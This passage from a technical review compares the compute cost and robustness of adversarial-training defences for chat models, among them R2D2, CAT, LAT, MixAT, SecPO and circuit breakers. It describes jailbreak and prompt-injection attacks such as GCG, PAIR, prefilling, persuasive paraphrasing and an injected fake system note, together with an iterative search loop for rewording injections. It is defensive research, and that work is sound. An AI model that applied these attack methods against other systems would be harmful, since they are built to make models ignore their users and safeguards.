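The extra compute brought little benefit. GCG succeeded on 0.7% of requests after R2D2 and 1.9% after training with embedding attacks alone. PAIR succeeded more often after R2D2 (6.5% versus 3.0%), as did prefilling (7.3% versus 4.3%), in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. The version with latent attacks did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one of the measures of robustness and general performance. These success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues checked by hand and found that their automatic judge sometimes counted harmless answers as successful attacks.

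The ninefold increase in compute over refusal training lowered attack success rates. For Llama 3 8B, adding embedding and latent attacks cut the success rate of PAIR from 14.3% to 3.3%, of GCG from 3.9% to 0.9%, and of prefilling from 13.5% to 6.8%.

### Costs in dollars

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, estimate the GPU rental cost of each method. Their own method, also called MixAT, rewords some of the harmful prompts before attacking the embeddings. Their estimates work out to $1.50 an hour for an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and $5 an hour for an H200, a newer GPU with much more memory. For R2D2, they priced the 128 GPU-hours from the original R2D2 paper instead of running the method themselves.

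| Model and method | GPUs | Time | Updates | Memory (GB) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr-7B** | | | | | |
| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16h | 500 | not given | $192.00 |
| CAT | 2 A100 | 6h 40m | 760 | 47 | $20.00 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 4h | 300 | 47 | $11.20 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 2h 5m | 300 | 52 | $10.60 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 1h 40m | 100 | 72 | $8.30 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | | |
| CAT | 3 A100 | 7h 10m | 760 | 57 | $32.30 |
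| MixAT | 3 A100 | 4h 50m | 300 | 57 | $21.90 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 1h 40m | 300 | 56 | $8.30 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 1h 25m | 100 | 78 | $7.10 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | | | | | |
| CAT | 2 H200 | 5h 40m | 760 | 93 | $56.70 |
| MixAT | 2 H200 | 3h | 300 | 99 | $30.20 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 2h 15m | 100 | 112 | $11.30 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | | | | | |
| CAT | 2 H200 | 11h 20m | 760 | 151 | $113.30 |
| MixAT | 2 H200 | 5h 15m | 300 | 198 | $52.70 |

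The table gives the 500 updates that Mazeika and colleagues describe. Dékány and colleagues report the same 16 hours but 2,000 updates, which matches Xhonneux and colleagues' count.

On Zephyr-7B, R2D2 costs 9.6 times as much as CAT, 17 times as much as MixAT on A100s and 23 times as much as LAT. Few developers would give up a safer model to save $192, but the ratios matter when a developer trains a much larger model or repeats the run dozens of times to find good settings.

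The choice of GPU can affect cost more than the choice of algorithm. MixAT's run on Llama 3 8B took 14.5 GPU-hours on A100s and 1.7 on an H200, with the same 300 updates, and the cost fell from $21.90 to $8.30. The run needed more memory than one of these A100s has, so Dékány and colleagues had to split it across three, and GPUs that share a model spend some of their time waiting for each other. LAT's $8.30 on Zephyr-7B is for an H200 run and CAT's $20 is for an A100 run, so part of the difference comes from hardware.

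The same problem affects the larger models. MixAT used two H200s for the 14-billion-parameter model, although the 99 gigabytes of memory it needed would fit on one, and LAT ran on one. CAT's cost doubled and MixAT's rose by 75% when the model grew from 14 to 32 billion parameters and the number of GPUs stayed at two.

There is no R2D2 run at these sizes. The closest run uses a version of MixAT that adds GCG attacks to a tenth of its training examples. It cost $242.70 on the 14-billion-parameter model, eight times as much as MixAT without GCG.

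### How the number of updates changes the ranking

MixAT costs less than CAT in this table because it runs for only 300 updates, while CAT runs for 760. Each MixAT update takes longer than a CAT update, by 52% on Zephyr-7B, 71% on Llama 3 8B, 34% on the 14-billion-parameter model and 17% on the largest model. The next table shows what the Zephyr-7B runs would cost if each had 300 updates.

| | GPUs | Seconds per update | Cost of the actual run | Cost at 300 updates |
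|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 2 A100 | 32 | $20.00 | $7.90 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 48 | $11.20 | $11.20 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 25 | $10.60 | $10.60 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 60 | $8.30 | $25.00 |

If every method ran for the same number of updates, CAT would use the least compute and LAT the most. On the same H200, a LAT update takes 2.4 times as long as a MixAT update, and LAT's actual run uses less compute than MixAT's only because it has a third as many updates.

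Comparing methods after an equal number of updates is also unfair, since they may differ in batch size and in how many updates they need. A proper comparison would record robustness throughout each run and measure how much compute each method had used when it reached a given level of robustness.

Dékány and colleagues also trained models on the reworded prompts alone, without perturbing the embeddings, for the same 300 updates on the same GPUs. These runs, which the tables above omit, give a rough idea of how much training time the embedding attack adds. Adding the attack lengthened the run by 41% on Zephyr-7B, 32% on Llama 3 8B, 20% on the 14-billion-parameter model and 75% on the largest. These increases are well below the ninefold ratio that Sheshadri and colleagues counted. Part of the reason may be the harmless conversations, which take time in both runs.

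### Time and memory on text classifiers

He et al. compared CAT and LAT under more closely matched conditions than the other teams did. They trained text classifiers on H200s with eight attack steps per update and texts of up to 512 tokens.

| | Examples per update | Seconds per update | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, CAT | 8 | 0.79 | 25.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B, LAT | 8 | 0.65 | 25.4 |
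| Qwen2.5-3B, CAT | 4 | 0.86 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LAT | 4 | 0.65 | 56.4 |

CAT took 21% longer than LAT on the smaller model and 33% longer on the larger one, although by the FLOP formulas it requires slightly less arithmetic at eight steps. The two programs do not time exactly the same part of the work, so a difference of this size may be due more to the code than to the methods.

LAT and CAT used almost the same amount of memory on Pythia-1.4B, and LAT used 10% more on Qwen2.5-3B. The gap was small even though LAT updated every weight here and CAT updated less than 1% as many. Most of the memory probably went to the activations that both methods store for the backward pass. In Dékány and colleagues' runs, LAT needed 20% to 53% more memory than CAT, depending on the model.

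He and colleagues also report the smallest savings over R2D2. Their version of R2D2 runs fewer tests per GCG iteration and trains on each saved attack repeatedly. In FLOPs per training example, it took 22 times as much computation as LAT on Llama-3.1-8B, but only about 5 times as much on Qwen2.5-3B and 6 times as much on Pythia-1.4B.

The ratio is higher for Llama partly because its run used four examples per update, while the other two used eight. The compute for Llama's attacks is therefore divided among half as many training examples.

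Using more compute on the attack did not reliably make the classifiers more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the Llama classifier 58% of the time after R2D2, 8% after CAT and 2% after LAT. R2D2 might have improved with more rounds, since compute limits restricted it to five. On a password-checking task, the order was reversed, with GCG fooling Pythia-1.4B 4% of the time after R2D2 and 88% after LAT. The password texts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so the ten tokens that GCG adds change them far more than they change a film review.

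### Why the savings differ

The table collects the ratios from all four papers.

| Source | What the ratio compares | R2D2's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Passes to attack one example, CAT or CAPO | 128.5 |
| | Passes in the whole run, CAPO | 299 |
| | Passes in the whole run, CAT | 708 |
| | Time per update, CAT or CAPO | 490 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Passes in the whole run, LAT | 729 |
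| | GPU-hours, LAT | 36 |
| Dékány and colleagues | Rental cost, CAT, MixAT and LAT | 9.6, 17 and 23 |
| He and colleagues | FLOPs per training example, CAT | 4 to 20 |
| | FLOPs per training example, LAT | 5 to 22 |

All but one of the ratios above 100 are pass counts, and the exception is a timing that looks unusually slow for R2D2. Ratios based on GPU-hours or money lie between about 10 and 36, and these are the ones that matter to someone paying for the hardware. The ratios in FLOPs are lower still, but they come from a version of R2D2 that does more training per attack.

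The estimates conflict most for CAT. Multiplying Xhonneux and colleagues' seconds per update by the number of updates gives 871 GPU-hours for R2D2 and 42 minutes for CAT, so R2D2 takes more than 1,250 times as much GPU time. In Dékány and colleagues' figures, also for A100s, R2D2 takes 9.6 times as much. Their estimate for R2D2 is 6.8 times lower, but most of the difference comes from CAT, which took 13.3 GPU-hours in their experiments, 19 times as long.

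The figure of 3.2 seconds per update is probably too low. By the FLOP rules, a CAT update on a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs if every text reaches the limit of 256 tokens. An A100 has a rated peak of 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOPs per second, so it would need 3.5 seconds even at full speed, which training never reaches. Shorter texts would reduce the time, but 3.2 seconds would still require unusually efficient code. Perhaps the GPU processed the batch in several groups and the measurement covers only one of them.

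The 13.3 GPU-hours may overstate what CAT needs, because the figure includes any time that one of the two GPUs spent waiting for the other. For seven-billion-parameter chat models, the best estimate from these experiments is a saving of about 10 to 40 times in GPU-hours.

### Robustness for the money

Dékány and colleagues tested the models with seven kinds of request, from plain harmful questions to GCG attacks, and calculated the at-least-one attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the seven succeeded. For Zephyr-7B, the cost of a training run was a poor predictor of how well it protected the model.

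| | Cost | GCG | PAIR | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | $0 | 85% | 97.5% | 100% |
| R2D2 | $192.00 | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| CAT | $20.00 | 12.5% | 55% | 67.5% |
| LAT, first version | $8.30 | 45% | 85% | 97.5% |
| LAT, second version | $8.30 | 20% | 27.5% | 52.5% |
| MixAT | $11.20 | 12.5% | 0% | 15% |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but for more than three-quarters of the requests, at least one attack in the set still succeeded. It was weakest against a set of persuasive rewordings, which succeeded 65% of the time. The two versions of LAT differ in how they preserve ordinary behaviour, and the paper gives a single cost for both. MixAT did far better overall at about the same cost as LAT, perhaps because it trains on reworded prompts like those used in several of the attacks.

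The larger models show the same pattern. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the at-least-one ASR was 92.5% after CAT, 75% after LAT and 15% after MixAT. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 82.5% after CAT and 7.5% after MixAT. MixAT cost less than half as much as CAT on that model.

These percentages are rough, because each of the 40 harmful requests changes a result by 2.5 points and different teams can get very different results from the same model. Dékány and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 7.5% of the time against the released R2D2 model and 42.5% against the released CAT version of Zephyr-7B. Xhonneux and colleagues reported almost the reverse, with 60% against R2D2 (40% in their prose) and 10% against CAT. PAIR's success depends on which model rewords the requests and how many attempts it is allowed, so the two teams may have run quite different attacks under the same name.

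### The cost of testing

Testing a model can take as much computation as training it. At 20 minutes per search, running GCG on 40 requests takes 13.3 GPU-hours on an A100, the same as the CAT run that Dékány and colleagues measured. That covers one attack on one model, and a developer comparing several settings has to repeat it for each.

The compute needed for testing also limits what researchers can find out. Xhonneux et al. used only the first 40 requests in the HarmBench test set because attacks such as GCG take so much compute. Their experiments still required at least 1,904 GPU-hours, enough for about 140 CAT runs at the speed Dékány et al. measured. He et al. estimate that their project used about 800 GPU-hours, although their largest model has eight billion parameters and a single update on the smaller ones takes less than a second.

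## Experiments with cheaper training attacks

The attack accounts for most of the extra compute in adversarial training, so researchers have tried to shorten it, prepare it in advance, run it on a smaller model, or get more robustness from each step. Starting embedding attacks from paraphrased prompts is one of the most effective changes, and it adds less than a dollar to a training run. Using a smaller model to generate the attacks also saves compute, but the defence fails if that model is too small.

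### One attack step instead of ten

When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with CAPO, one attack step lowered GCG's success rate about as much as ten did. Using one step instead of ten would cut a CAPO update from 1,536 passes to 384 and a CAT update from 304 to 160.

Training time would probably fall by less, because much of a chat model's training uses harmless conversations. Dékány and colleagues trained models with and without a ten-step embedding attack. If every step takes equally long, a one-step attack would have shortened their runs by 26% on Zephyr-7B, 15% on Qwen2.5-14B and 39% on Qwen2.5-32B.

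This finding comes from one small model and one attack. A developer would need to repeat the comparison on a larger model, with reworded prompts as well as GCG, before relying on the result.

### Embedding attacks that start from paraphrases

CAT perturbs the embeddings of a plainly worded request, and its size limit keeps the perturbation close to that wording. A real attacker can reword the whole request. MixAT therefore begins with a paraphrase. Another language model rewrites the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, a technique called PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), and PGD then runs ten steps on the paraphrase's embeddings. If *R*(*x*) is the set of paraphrases of request *x*, the attack searches

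$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

By default, MixAT attacks paraphrases in about half of its batches and plain requests in the others. Writing the paraphrases costs less than $1 per run.

The table shows how well different combinations protected Zephyr-7B. The last four columns give the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded after training.

| Training attack | Share of paraphrases | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack |
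|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 0% | 47.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Paraphrases only | 100% | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 77.5% |
| Both, in separate batches | 50% | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 50% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15% |
| MixAT | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

A model trained only on embedding attacks is still vulnerable to persuasive rewording, and one trained only on paraphrases is still vulnerable to GCG. Training on both cuts the at-least-one ASR from more than 75% to 15%, and using paraphrases in only a tenth of the batches achieves most of that improvement.

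The version with separate batches, called DualAT, skips PGD whenever it uses paraphrases, so it should take less compute than MixAT. DualAT was almost as robust as MixAT on Zephyr-7B, but on Llama 3 8B at least one attack succeeded on 37.5% of requests after DualAT and 25% after MixAT.

Small differences between these figures mean little. Dékány and colleagues tested one CAT model three times, generating new attacks each time, and the at-least-one ASR was 70%, 40% and 55%. The MixAT model's results ranged only from 12.5% to 17.5%. Attack results seem to vary most for models with intermediate robustness.

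### Adding GCG to a tenth of the examples

MixAT's main remaining weakness is GCG, so Dékány and colleagues also tried a version that uses GCG on 10% of the attacked examples. Each GCG search ran for 100 iterations instead of the usual 500, and PGD then perturbed the embeddings of the result.

| | Time, MixAT | Time, with GCG | GCG success | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2h 5m | 16h | 12.5% → 2.5% | 15% → 7.5% |
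| Llama 3 8B | 1h 40m | 12h 50m | 22.5% → 2.5% | 25% → 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3h | 24h 15m | 5% → 2.5% | 15% → 5% |

On the same GPUs, training took 7.7 to 8.1 times as long. Dékány and colleagues describe the increase as fivefold in one place and eightfold in another, and the measured times support the second figure.

GCG searches can account for nearly all of the added time. If MixAT attacks eight examples per update, as CAT does, then 300 updates include about 240 GCG searches. The extra 14 hours on Zephyr-7B work out to about 3.5 minutes per search, close to the 4 minutes expected for a fifth of a 20-minute search on an A100. By comparison, a whole MixAT update takes 25 seconds.

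The GCG version roughly halved the at-least-one ASR on the two smaller models and cut it by two-thirds on the largest. That reduction may be worth an extra $70 on Zephyr-7B, but a developer who can add only one thing to CAT would benefit far more from paraphrases.

### Attacks prepared in advance

A developer can also generate all the attacks against the original model, store them, and train on the stored set. Normal adversarial training attacks the current model before each update, so it generates a new attack every time it uses an example. MixAT goes through its data twice, so storing the attacks could halve the compute it uses to generate them. CAT goes through its data five times, so storing them could reduce that compute by up to four-fifths.

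Dékány and colleagues tested a static version of MixAT and found that it was much less robust. On Zephyr-7B, the at-least-one ASR rose from 15% to 25%. On Llama 3 8B it rose from 25% to 55%. (Their prose gives slightly different figures, 12.5% to 25% and 25% to 52.5%.)

On Llama 3 8B, PAIR's success rate rose from 2.5% to 30% and GCG's from 22.5% to 40%. Even plain harmful requests, which had never worked against the normal MixAT model, succeeded 12.5% of the time. The likely reason for these increases is that a perturbation calculated for the original weights soon stops working on the updated model. The model then learns little from training on it, and the training data never includes new perturbations that would still work.

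### A smaller update and a pruned attack model

He et al. try to reduce the compute for both parts of LAT, the weight update and the attack. Their experiments use text classifiers, so they measure whether an attack flips a label, such as positive to negative for a film review. The experiments do not show whether a chat model would resist jailbreaks.

**The update.** Their method, LAT-ReFT, freezes the classifier and trains a small correction to the activations at one layer. The correction, called representation fine-tuning (ReFT), changes an activation vector *h* to

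$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix *R* selects a few directions in the activation space, 64 in the main experiments. *W* and *b* determine the new values along those directions, and the rest of *h* stays the same. Together, *R*, *W* and *b* have 0.0066% as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B. The backward pass can stop at the corrected layer and skip the frozen weights' gradients.

The attack runs PGD on a pruned copy of the model that lacks a quarter of the neurons in its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters. He et al. score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then summing the absolute values over a sample of training texts. They remove the lowest-scoring neurons. They then train the full model with the perturbation found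 on the pruned copy.

| | FLOPs per example, LAT | FLOPs per example, LAT-ReFT | Saving | GCG success, LAT | GCG success, LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 167.0 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 139.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 16% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 39.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 41% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 19.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 31% | 14% | 33% |

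The average saving is 29.6%. GCG succeeded at least 97% of the time against the undefended classifiers, so LAT-ReFT still provides a good deal of protection, but on film reviews it failed two to eight times as often as full LAT. LAT-ReFT did better than full LAT on a spam-detection task, where GCG fooled Pythia-1.4B 8% of the time after LAT-ReFT and 29% after LAT. All these tests used only ten GCG iterations, and a longer search might succeed more often.

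Pruning seems to account for only a small part of the savings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formulas give about 120 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOPs with a pruned attack model and 139.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> with an unpruned one. The unpruned figure nearly matches the reported total, so the reported saving on Llama seems to come entirely from the smaller update. On Qwen2.5-3B, pruning accounts for roughly a quarter of the saving. The rest comes from the smaller update and from attacking layer 18 instead of layer 8, which shortens the backward pass.

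The largest practical benefit may be lower memory use. Peak memory fell from 25.4 to 11.0 gigabytes on Pythia-1.4B and from 56.4 to 14.8 gigabytes on Qwen2.5-3B, enough to move the Qwen job from a data-centre GPU to a consumer one.

Pruning more of the attack model quickly ruins the defence. These results are for Pythia-1.4B on film reviews:

| MLP neurons removed | GCG success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
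| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 75% | 95% |

Removing a quarter of the neurons cut the FLOPs of a training step by about 20%. Removing half would save more, but it left the classifier almost as vulnerable to attack as one without adversarial training, presumably because perturbations that work on the pruned copy no longer work on the full model. The choice of neurons matters just as much. When He and colleagues removed a random 25%, GCG succeeded 95% of the time.

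Reducing the number of trained parameters has a similar limit. GCG attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 15% of the time with 64 directions in the ReFT correction, 56% with 32, and 94% with 4. Even 64 directions account for a negligible share of the total compute, so a developer has little reason to use fewer.

### A regularizer for the embedding matrix

The methods above change how the attack finds its perturbations. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, keep CAT's attack and change the loss. They derive the new loss from a theory of why training on embedding attacks can protect against text attacks.

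The theory concerns a linear transformer, a simplified model whose attention layer lacks the usual nonlinear step. Its prompt contains *N* solved examples of a regression problem, and it has to use them to predict the answer for a new input. During training, an attack moves the embedding of each example by up to *ε*. At test time, a different attack moves the last *M* inputs themselves, before the model embeds them, by up to *ρ*. This second attack stands in for a jailbreak that adds text to the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the model's expected error *𝓡* under the test attack satisfies

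$$\mathcal{R} \le O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

Here *σ<sub>i</sub>* are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and *σ*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest. A larger training perturbation *ε* increases the denominator and so lowers the bound. Intuitively, any change to the input affects the model through the embeddings. An input change of size *ρ* moves an embedding by at most *ρ* times the largest singular value, so training on perturbations at least that large covers the input change.

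The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error. The actual error could behave differently, especially since the trained embedding matrix, and therefore its singular values, also depends on *ε*. The theorem also assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't address the main difficulty with text, that tokens are discrete.

According to the bound, the largest singular values should not be too large and the smallest should not be too small. Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, therefore adds a penalty to CAT's loss:

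$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}} = L_{\text{CAT}} + \beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2$$

Here *σ̄* is the mean singular value and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating the singular values adds time to every update but requires no extra attack steps.

The experiments covered six chat models, each trained for 60 updates. The win rate in the table is the share of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's, adjusted for length. Each pair of figures gives CAT first, then ER-CAT.

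| | Extra time | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate before training | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 9% | 12.6%, 16.4% | 7.8%, 16.0% | 76.9% | 36.7%, 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 13% | 7.4%, 7.6% | 12.2%, 16.2% | 91.0% | 15.8%, 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18% | 23.6%, 15.6% | 13.4%, 4.6% | 86.7% | 67.5%, 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 3.4%, 2.4% | 5.0%, 3.8% | 86.0% | 45.7%, 29.7% |
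| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 20.6%, 16.8% | 15.2%, 13.6% | 91.1% | 77.1%, 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 36% | 18.0%, 16.0% | 4.4%, 3.6% | 64.0% | 41.8%, 40.4% |

ER-CAT clearly improved the trade-off on Llama-2-7B, where both attacks succeeded much less often and the win rate hardly changed. On Vicuna-7B it preserved far more of the model's usefulness, but PAIR succeeded twice as often. On Llama-3.1-8B the win rate dropped by another 16 points, while robustness to each attack improved by about one point.

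It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B were more useful and less robust with ER-CAT. Changing *β* from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on usefulness or robustness. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would separate the effects of the two changes.

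The baseline CAT runs used 60 updates and took 13 to 17 minutes on the models with seven or eight billion parameters. On Vicuna-7B, this training cut GCG's success rate from 84.6% to 12.6%. Most of the original CAT runs used 780 updates. Evidently, 60 are enough to cause both a large gain in robustness and a large loss of capability.

### SecPO: paying for text attacks

Embedding attacks do not seem to work for every problem. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tried them in training to defend against prompt injection and found them faster than text attacks but not effective. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. The model should carry out the user's task and ignore the hidden instructions.

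The existing defence, Meta-SecAlign, trains on fixed injections written from templates. On a test with similar fixed injections, it lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 98.1% to 1.8%. But when an attacker could keep rewriting the injection, the success rate was between 84.6% and 95.1%. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who adapts.

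SecPO searches for new text attacks throughout training, using a version of PAIR:

1. An outside language model proposes eight ways to word the injection.
2. The model in training responds to each one.
3. A second outside model scores how far each response follows the injected instruction, from 1 to 10, and suggests improvements.
4. The search keeps the best injection and repeats the process, for 30 rounds in total.

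Each training example thus goes through 240 attack attempts. The run on Llama-3.1-8B covered 19,157 examples, or about 4.6 million attempts, and took 18 hours on 16 H200s. That is 288 GPU-hours, compared with 1.7 for MixAT on a similar model. At the $5 per hour that Dékány and colleagues assume for an H200, the GPUs would cost $1,440, before any fees for the two outside models. SecPO's dataset is much larger than MixAT's, so the GPU-hours are not a direct comparison of the two attacks.

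Chen and colleagues chose this search partly because the fastest gradient-based text attacks take about one GPU-minute per example. Their run works out to 54 GPU-seconds per example, including the weight updates, so the search saved little GPU time by that measure. But the attempts for different examples run in parallel, much of the work happens on outside servers, and the injections are readable text, like those a real attacker would write.

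SecPO also changes the training loss. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply to another while keeping it near a reference model, here the undefended original. The difficulty is that the original model, when it reads an injection, tends to obey it, so DPO holds the new model close to bad behaviour. SecPO gives the reference model the clean prompt instead. Let *x* be the clean prompt, *x*′ the same prompt with the injection, *y* the reply that does the user's task, and *ŷ* the reply that obeys the injection. With *θ* for the current weights and *θ*<sub>0</sub> for the original ones, SecPO calculates

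$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x')}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x')}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

and minimises log(1 + *e*<sup>−*βh*</sup>). This loss falls as *h* rises, and *β* controls how strongly the reference matters. CAPO's *h* has the same form, with an embedding perturbation in place of the injection. Giving the reference model a different prompt requires no extra passes.

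The next table separates the effect of the searched attacks from the effect of the loss. In the first two tests, another language model gets up to 800 attempts per example. In the third, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning gets ten.

| | Fixed attacks, DPO | Searched attacks, DPO | Searched attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
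| TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B, saved attacks** | | | |
| Genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The average score on six tests of general ability barely changed after SecPO, rising from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen.

Chen and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on injections saved from the Llama run, so it needed no separate search. Training took 7 hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU-hours. Attack success rates were about as low as Llama's, whereas training on saved attacks had worked poorly for MixAT. One possible explanation is that SecPO's search targeted a model that was growing more robust, so later injections had to be stronger, while all of static MixAT's attacks targeted the untrained model. Readable text can also work against several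 models, while an embedding perturbation is specific to one model's embeddings.

Training several models on the saved injections reduces the search compute per model. With ten models, the search's 288 GPU-hours would come to about 29 per model, roughly half of what it took to train Qwen itself.

### When robustness to embedding attacks carries over to text

Training on embedding attacks protects chat models well against GCG, but it gave much less protection against PAIR's reworded requests in tests by Dékány and colleagues. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training (CAT).

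| | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85% → 12.5% | 97.5% → 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 80% → 37.5% | 95% → 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5% → 7.5% | 67.5% → 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% → 20% | 77.5% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% → 5% | 82.5% → 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% → 12.5% | 97.5% → 65% |

CAT made almost no difference to how well PAIR worked on the two Llama models. This is consistent with CAT's use of small perturbations, which stay near the original wording, while a persuasive paraphrase can be far from it. That distance also explains why MixAT gains so much by starting from paraphrases.

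Fu and Wang found that CAT protected much better against PAIR, lowering its success rate from 64.4% to 7.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 41.8% to 5.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave PAIR ten rounds to refine a prompt, while Dékány and colleagues ran 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each, for up to 60 attempts. Fu and Wang's CAT models were also far less useful on ordinary requests, and a model that answers badly or refuses often will give fewer harmful answers too. The results therefore differ partly because of how many attempts the attacker gets and how much capability the developer is willing to lose.

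The length of the attack also matters. An addition nearly as long as the prompt can change the activations far more than the small perturbations LAT trains on, which may be why LAT failed on the short password texts that He and colleagues used, while R2D2 held up well.

Embedding attacks may also be poorly suited to training against prompt injection because an injected instruction can be harmless in itself. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the injected text is presented as a system note requiring an anagram of the word "fire" as a final check. A model can't resist this by learning to refuse dangerous topics more firmly. It has to detect that the instruction came from the wrong source, and a small numerical change to the embeddings may not imitate a new, plausible instruction well enough to teach that.

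## Representation rerouting, which trains without an attack

Representation rerouting skips the search for an attack that CAT, LAT and R2D2 all run before each weight update. It trains on harmful text and changes the activations that such text produces, so that the model can no longer continue it properly. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained two chat models this way in 20 minutes each on one A100. They call the safeguard a circuit breaker because the model breaks off as it begins a harmful answer.

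Many different jailbreaks lead to the same kind of answer, so if training disrupts the activations behind that answer, the developer should not need to anticipate the prompt.

### Two sets of text and two versions of the model

The harmful set contains harmful requests with harmful replies. The retain set contains text that the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If the model already refuses harmful requests, the retain set also includes examples of those refusals.

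Training compares two versions of the model. One is the frozen original, and the other has LoRA adapters, which are the only part that training changes. Each update has five steps:

1. Draw some texts from each set.
2. Run both versions forward on all of them and record the activations at layers 10 and 20.
3. For the harmful texts, calculate how closely the two versions' activations point in the same direction.
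4. For the retained texts, calculate the distance between the two versions' activations.
5. Combine the two results into one loss and update the adapters.

Let *h* be the frozen version's activations on a harmful text and *h*′ the adapted version's, and let *r* and *r*′ be the same for a retained text. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{harm}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|r - r'\|_2$$

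The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction. Because of the maximum with 0, the loss stops turning them once they are at right angles to that direction. The retain loss keeps the activations on other text where they were.

The balance between the losses changes during training. At update *t* of *T*,

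$$L = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big) L_{\text{harm}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

At first the loss on harmful texts gets nearly all the weight, and by the end of training the two losses are weighted equally. Zou and colleagues set *α* to 5 for Mistral-7B and 10 for Llama-3-8B.

The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead of a harmful answer. The later layers receive activations unlike those that used to produce one, and the model outputs a refusal or gibberish.

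### One extra forward pass

An ordinary LoRA update takes about 4*NT* FLOPs per text, for one forward and one backward pass. Rerouting adds a forward pass through the frozen version of the model, which takes another 2*NT*. The figures in this table are calculated from the FLOP rules used earlier, not measured.

| | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in *NT* | Relative to LoRA fine-tuning |
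|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Rerouting, all layers | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Rerouting, stopping at layer 20 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 1 |
| CAT with ten attack steps, harmful example | 24 | 24 | 48 | 12 |

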